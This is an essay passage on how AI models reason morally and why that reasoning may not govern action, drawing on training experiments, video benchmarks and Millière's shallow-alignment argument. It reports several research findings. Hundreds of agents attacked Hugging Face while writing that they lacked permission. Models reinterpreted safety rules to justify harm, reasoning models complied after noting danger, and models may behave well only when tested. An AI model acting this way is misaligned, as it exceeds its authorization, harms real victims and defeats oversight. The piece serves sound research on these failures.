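An experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) suggests how to tell whether a student model has learned its teacher's reasons or only a shortcut to the same verdicts. The researchers first trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents explaining a set of preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents explained the preferences by the value of affordability, and the other's by a fondness for American things. They then trained both copies on the same examples of those preferences. Afterward, the first copy preferred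 cheaper options in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. Since the examples were identical, the explanations must have caused the difference.

Li and colleagues also compared ways of writing rules for an AI agent. Models sometimes reinterpreted their own safety rules to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, this happened 20% of the time after training on five bare rules, 12% when the rules came with detailed subrules, and 2% when they came with explanations. In Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. Explaining the rules seems to make models less likely to reinterpret them this way, though detailed subrules helped too.

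Researchers could adapt the cheese experiment to the care home. Suppose two teachers both recommend waiting whenever a resident refuses a sedative, but the first teacher's maps give most weight to the refusal and the second's to the danger of sedating frail people. Students trained only on the verdicts would have identical training, so they would have no reason to differ. Students trained on the maps should give different answers when a resident refuses a harmless wash, because only the first teacher's reason for waiting still applies. If they give the same answer, they probably learned nothing from the maps beyond the verdicts.

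A second test would compare a student trained on maps with one trained only on verdicts, using cases unlike any in the training set. Both might agree with the teacher 95% of the time on agitated residents and still differ on these new cases. The test would show which student stops to look for a cause when a resident struggles only if someone touches his left arm, and carries on when the resident just happens to be holding a blue cup.

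Researchers could also adapt the test for weighing by changing how much refusal counts in the teacher's maps, having the teacher decide the training cases again, and training a new student on the results. If the structure transfers, the new student's choices should differ from the first student's in the way weighing predicts, even in kinds of cases that neither student trained on. This test relies only on the student's choices, so it would work even for a student that produces no text.

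## When sound moral reasoning does not govern action

A robot that has learned all of its teacher's reasons can still treat Mr Johnson badly. Good moral reasoning can fail to reach conduct at four points, listed here in the order in which a robot would come to them:

1. Deliberation never starts, because nothing marks the situation as a moral one. The robot is pushing Mr Johnson to lunch and passes a resident who is crying quietly. Its task is the wheelchair, so it keeps going.
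2. Deliberation starts from a wrong picture. The robot finds a man lying on the floor, assumes he has fallen, and reasons with great care about how to lift him without upsetting him. He is doing his physiotherapy.
3. The conclusion loses to another goal, which may come from the model's training or from its task. The robot concludes that it should let Mr Johnson calm down before washing him, but its schedule has every resident washed by nine, so it washes him.
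4. The conclusion fades over a long task. In the morning the robot agrees to phone Mr Johnson's daughter before giving him any sedative. By evening it has done three hundred other jobs, and it gives him one without phoning.

The robot's log would contain no moral reasoning about the crying resident. In the case of the wash, it might contain an excellent argument for waiting. Training the robot to argue better would do nothing for the crying resident and might do little for Mr Johnson.

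### Noticing that there is something to decide

Yaacov assumes that something has already flagged a situation as morally significant before his design takes over. Flagging is itself hard. Suppose a robot meets 1,000 situations a day, five of which call for deliberation, and its detector catches 95% of those five but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will raise about 55 alarms a day, of which only about five are genuine. If each alarm leads to 40 seconds of deliberation, the robot will spend about 36 minutes a day deliberating, mostly because of false alarms. A less sensitive detector would save time but would miss more people like the crying resident.

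The fast model that Yaacov wants to train could flag situations for deliberation, since it handles every situation anyway. But it would learn from cases the slow model had deliberated about, which must all have been flagged already, so it would have no examples of the situations that were missed. A separate monitor would have the same problem. As Lazar points out, any system that controls a model's behaviour from outside also has to make normative judgements.

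Written test cases are a poor measure of moral sensitivity. Lazar says that anyone who has reduced a real situation to under 500 words has already done almost all of that work. Video leaves more of it to the model. *EgoNormia* (2025), a benchmark by Rezaei and colleagues, shows models first-person clips of daily life and has them choose among possible next actions. It tests everyday social norms, such as keeping people safe and staying out of their way. Models did worse than people, even though they were good at recognising what was in the picture and at abstract reasoning. The researchers attributed this mainly to errors about which norms make sense in a situation and which should come first. The benchmark doesn't use sound, so models had no access to audible cues such as crying.

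However, some of the answers marked as correct are doubtful. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *NoRA*, reviewed these answers and found that people often disagreed with them. In a clip of someone mowing a lawn, the marked answer is about clearing up later and ignores the danger from the mower. In another clip, the marked answer depends on a bottle that happens to be in view and ignores a child's safety, so a model that attended to the child would have lost a mark.

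### Finding reasons in a video

For their own benchmark, published in June 2026, Li and colleagues dropped the multiple choice. Annotators spent 30 to 45 minutes on each of 190 clips, which each show a decision moment of about five seconds. They wrote down the visible facts, then the reasons those facts supply, then the actions those reasons support. For the lawn, an invented example would be "a child is standing near the mower", "the blades could throw a stone at her" and "stop the mower". Annotators could list several reasonable actions. Each annotation is a small moral map of a scene that came with no written description.

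Twelve models, from the GPT, Gemini, Gemma, Qwen, Grok, GLM and Kimi families, then proposed actions for the same clips and justified them. The researchers compared each answer with the annotators' map on three scores between 0 and 1: Q_A for the actions, Q_F for the facts, and Q_S for whether the model had attached the right facts and reasons to each action. The overall score is

R = (Q_A × Q_F × Q_S)^(1/3).

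Because the formula multiplies the scores, a high score can't fully make up for a low one. A model with 0.9 for actions, 0.9 for facts and 0.3 for support gets 0.62, whereas a simple average would give it 0.7.

Models often found a plausible action and the relevant facts, but they were worse at finding the other reasonable actions. They also often failed to connect an action to the facts and reasons that supported it. Even GPT-5.4, given the annotators' instructions, scored only 0.55. GPT-5.2, with a prompt that specified the order of facts, reasons and actions, reached about 70% of GPT-5.4's score.

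A score of 0.55 is hard to judge because, as Lazar, who worked on the study, acknowledges, there is no human baseline to show what an ordinary person would score. When the researchers put wrong reasons into the annotators' own maps and left the facts and actions alone, the maps still scored 0.83. Bad reasons alone therefore can't explain a score of 0.55, and the model's facts or actions must also have differed from the annotators'. Those differences aren't necessarily mistakes, since people also disagree about what to do. On 20 clips that two people annotated independently, agreement was 0.91 for the reasons but only 0.61 for the final choice of action.

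Both benchmarks also select a moment of decision and ask the model what to do, so the model doesn't have to notice that a decision is needed. To test whether a robot would notice the crying resident, researchers would have to give it an errand, say nothing about ethics, and see whether it stopped. Lazar similarly suggests taking logs of real agents in which something morally relevant is known to have happened and checking whether a model can identify it on its own.

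### When trained norms conflict

Suppose the robot does notice, and describes the situation correctly. Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, published that June, argues that current training still gives it no reliable way to resolve a conflict between norms. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these norms sometimes conflict.
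2. The training rewards certain kinds of response to certain kinds of request. A model that has learned to refuse to explain how to build a bomb will usually refuse to explain how to build a missile, but the lesson does not carry over reliably to requests of an unfamiliar kind.
3. When a request sets two trained dispositions against each other, the one that the wording activates more strongly wins. No further process asks which norm matters more in this case.
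4. People can be manipulated in similar ways, but they are much more resilient, because they can stop and ask which of two obligations is weightier in the circumstances.
5. More training of the same kind will therefore not solve the problem. Developers will correct each failure after somebody has found it, and people who want to misuse the model will find another.

The fourth premise describes what Ross thought people do when prima facie duties conflict. On Millière's account, a model trained to keep promises and to prevent accidents would act on whichever duty the request made more prominent.

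The second premise has experimental support. Millière cites findings that training on human preferences mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer, and that fine-tuning rarely removes abilities the model acquired earlier. A little further training can bring back the unwanted behaviour.

The fourth premise is harder to assess. Millière supports it with psychological research on how people override their intuitions, but he accepts that they often fail to do so when they are hurried, tired or frightened, which is when fraudsters tend to approach them. Night shifts in care homes can involve similar conditions, so a direct test would put the same conflicts to carers and models under the same time pressure. Millière replies that human performance should not set the standard. Society expects self-driving cars to have fewer accidents than human drivers, and a system that could do great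 harm ought to resist manipulation better than a person would.

The third premise looks the most vulnerable, because many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Millière considers this and says that real deliberation about norms would require at least four things: detecting conflicts reliably, even in unfamiliar settings; judging accurately how relevant and strong each norm is; explicitly weighing the norms to resolve the conflict; and acting consistently with the result. He found that DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, sometimes noted in its reasoning that a request might be dangerous and then complied. OpenAI's o1 resisted manipulation better than the older GPT-4o on one benchmark, but the most effective techniques still succeeded against it 28% of the time.

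These failures are evidence against the safety of R1 and o1, but they don't show that the models were unable to deliberate. When R1 noted the danger and complied anyway, it met at least part of Millière's first requirement but failed the last one. This gap between reasoning and conduct needs a different remedy from an inability to reason.

### Lazar's bet

Lazar is more hopeful. He thinks models are already much closer to some aspects of moral competence than people generally believe, and that there are realistic ways to take them further. He concedes that learning to recognise reasons may not be an especially promising route to acting on them, since few people who want to behave better start with a doctorate in moral philosophy. But he bets on this route because AI agents will face situations too varied for anyone to write a rule for each, so they will need to recognise the reasons for themselves.

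He thinks a model also needs coherence between how it represents a situation and how it is disposed to act. He describes moral character as enough understanding to tell right from wrong, enough coherence to act on that understanding, and a moral outlook coherent enough that both hold in situations unlike the model's training.

Lazar and Millière draw different conclusions from much the same behaviour. Lazar is impressed that models decide sensibly which requests to answer for millions of users, while Millière is worried that a determined person can still get them to answer requests they should refuse. Both can be right, because if a model responds well to 999 requests in 1,000, an ordinary user will rarely see it fail, but someone trying to misuse it can keep rewording a request until it does. Most users in a care home would be ordinary ones, but Mr Johnson's nephew might try to misuse the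 model.

Evidence from later models partly supports both Millière and Lazar. Reasoning does not by itself supply what Millière says is missing. Turning reasoning on made almost no difference to how often GPT-5.4 helped people evade unjust rules. In Blandfort and colleagues' experiments, it made models less susceptible to emotional appeals but more inclined to copy bad examples. But when Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4 to give users good ethical advice, the model also behaved much better as an agent in the company's own tests. This is the best evidence for Lazar's bet, since practice in explaining reasons changed what the model did.

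That result is compatible with Millière's view. He calls OpenAI's work on training models to reason about its safety policies before they answer promising. With this method, o1 gave fewer harmful answers and refused fewer harmless requests. His argument is therefore best read as a criticism of training that rewards only the response. It remains unclear whether training on reasons can make a model reliable when people try to mislead it.

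### What a model says it would do

One way to study the gap is to ask a model both what is right and what it would do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (April 2026) took this approach with cases in which someone witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The crimes were assault, fraud and burglary, each at four levels of seriousness. The assaults ranged from a shove in a hallway to a beating that breaks bones. Each case came with one of three questions: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, or "Do you report it in that situation?"

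The researchers ran 1,296 prompts three times each on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek V3.1. On average, the models answered more than 90% of the time that reporting was right, and that they would do it themselves. They predicted that people would report only about half the time, and much less often when the culprit was close to the witness. For instance, when a witness's best friend was burgling a house, o3-mini answered that reporting him was right but that loyalty would stop people from doing it.

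The models' stated decisions thus followed their judgements of what is right much more closely than their predictions about people. It is consistent to expect most people to keep a lost wallet while handing it in oneself, though the researchers call the models' pattern an inconsistency and worry that it will make their advice insensitive. The more serious worry is that models gave friendship and family so little weight when judging what is right. On Ross's view such ties are the basis of real duties, and it isn't obvious that a man should report his sister for shoving someone in a hallway.

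The wording may explain some of this. In the prompts, "someone" witnesses the crime and the culprit is "their" best friend, but the question is what "you" do. A model could reasonably interpret "you" as a bystander with no tie to the culprit, and so no reason to keep quiet out of loyalty. Asking about "your best friend" would remove the ambiguity. The check on the predictions is also weak. Four people judged 80 of the cases, but the paper describes them as deciding whether each crime *should* be reported, not whether people would report it.

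### Why a described choice is not an act

Even with better wording, a model's "yes" to the third question is a statement about itself, which may be false, and the model has not actually reported anyone. The experimenter has already described the situation, picked out what matters and reduced the options to two. Answering "yes" requires no sacrifice from the model, and it has no other task to complete at the time.

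An act is usually a series of small steps, and the moral choice may not appear in any of them. If someone asks the robot whether it would sedate a frightened man against his will, it will probably say no. That evening, its task list includes "give evening medication, room 6", with no mention of fear or consent. The robot can carry out the task without changing its earlier answer, because it never connects the two.

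The difference between an act and an answer depends on whether the output has effects and whether the model produces it while pursuing some other goal. Both can be text, since AI agents act by writing commands. For a chatbot, giving advice is itself an act, and so is refusing to help somebody evade a bad rule, which makes tests of such refusals better evidence about conduct than most. Lazar says that the forced choices his group used to study the coherence of models' values are not meant to predict what models would choose in the real world.

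Simulated tasks come closer to action. A researcher can give a model tools, a job and a temptation, as Anthropic did with its blackmail scenarios. But Lazar notes that a model may recognise that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it believes somebody is checking would then pass the test.

### Agents that knew they lacked permission

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents together attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the evaluation organisation METR and Redwood's chief scientist, examined the agents' written reasoning. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents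 often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and the investigators found none that had concluded it was allowed. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", one wrote. Such remarks seldom changed what an agent did. One agent decided not to take part, and a few held back from particular steps. Another reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Some sought permission from one another. One asked the others before writing to a real person, and dropped the idea when another objected that this would be manipulative. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and warn that it made mistakes.

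If the agents' reasoning reflects what drove them, most of them noticed the problem and described it correctly, but still put passing the test first. This resembles R1's behaviour, but the system was much more capable and the victims were real. It supports Millière's claim that better general reasoning does not automatically make a model behave well. It fits his third premise less well, because nobody had worded a request to make the wrong norm prominent. The pressure came from an impossible task and from the other agents.

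The agent that gave up writing to a stranger is a small piece of evidence that moral objections can sometimes change what an agent does. A second agent's objection stopped it, although its own doubts might not have. A care home could therefore require a second system to approve any sedation. But the second system would need to be somewhat independent of the first, and its silence should not count as consent. In another case, one of the OpenAI agents gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a plan, got no reply, and went ahead.

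### Keeping to a conclusion over a long task

The robot that forgot to phone Mr Johnson's daughter had reached the right conclusion, and it could have forgotten even without a competing goal. A model can take in only so much text at once, so the software that runs it on long tasks may drop or summarise the earlier parts. "Discussed sedation with daughter" would summarise the morning's conversation accurately but leave out the promise. Even if the chance of losing the promise were only 1% at each job, and the jobs were independent, the robot would still have it after 100 jobs only about 37% of the time.

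Few experiments address this because, as Snoswell and colleagues found, tests of moral competence rarely go beyond a single decision. Researchers could study it using transcripts like those from OpenAI, many of which run to millions of tokens. They could collect the runs in which an agent wrote early on that an action was off limits, and count how many of those agents later took it anyway.

One safeguard is to store the promise outside the model, in Mr Johnson's moral map, and make the robot consult the map before it gives anyone a drug. This works if the robot recognises that the entry covers what it is about to do. If a doctor has added a mild sedative to the evening medication, the robot may not recognise that "phone before sedating" applies when it reaches item fourteen.

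An experiment could also test whether a robot breaks a promise because it has forgotten it or because something else overrules it. Researchers would have a simulated robot make the promise, give it ten, a hundred or a thousand ordinary jobs, and then tell it to give the evening medication. Afterwards they would ask whether it had promised anybody anything. If the robot has given the sedative and has no record of the promise, it needs a better memory, but a better memory will not help if it can still repeat the promise word for word.
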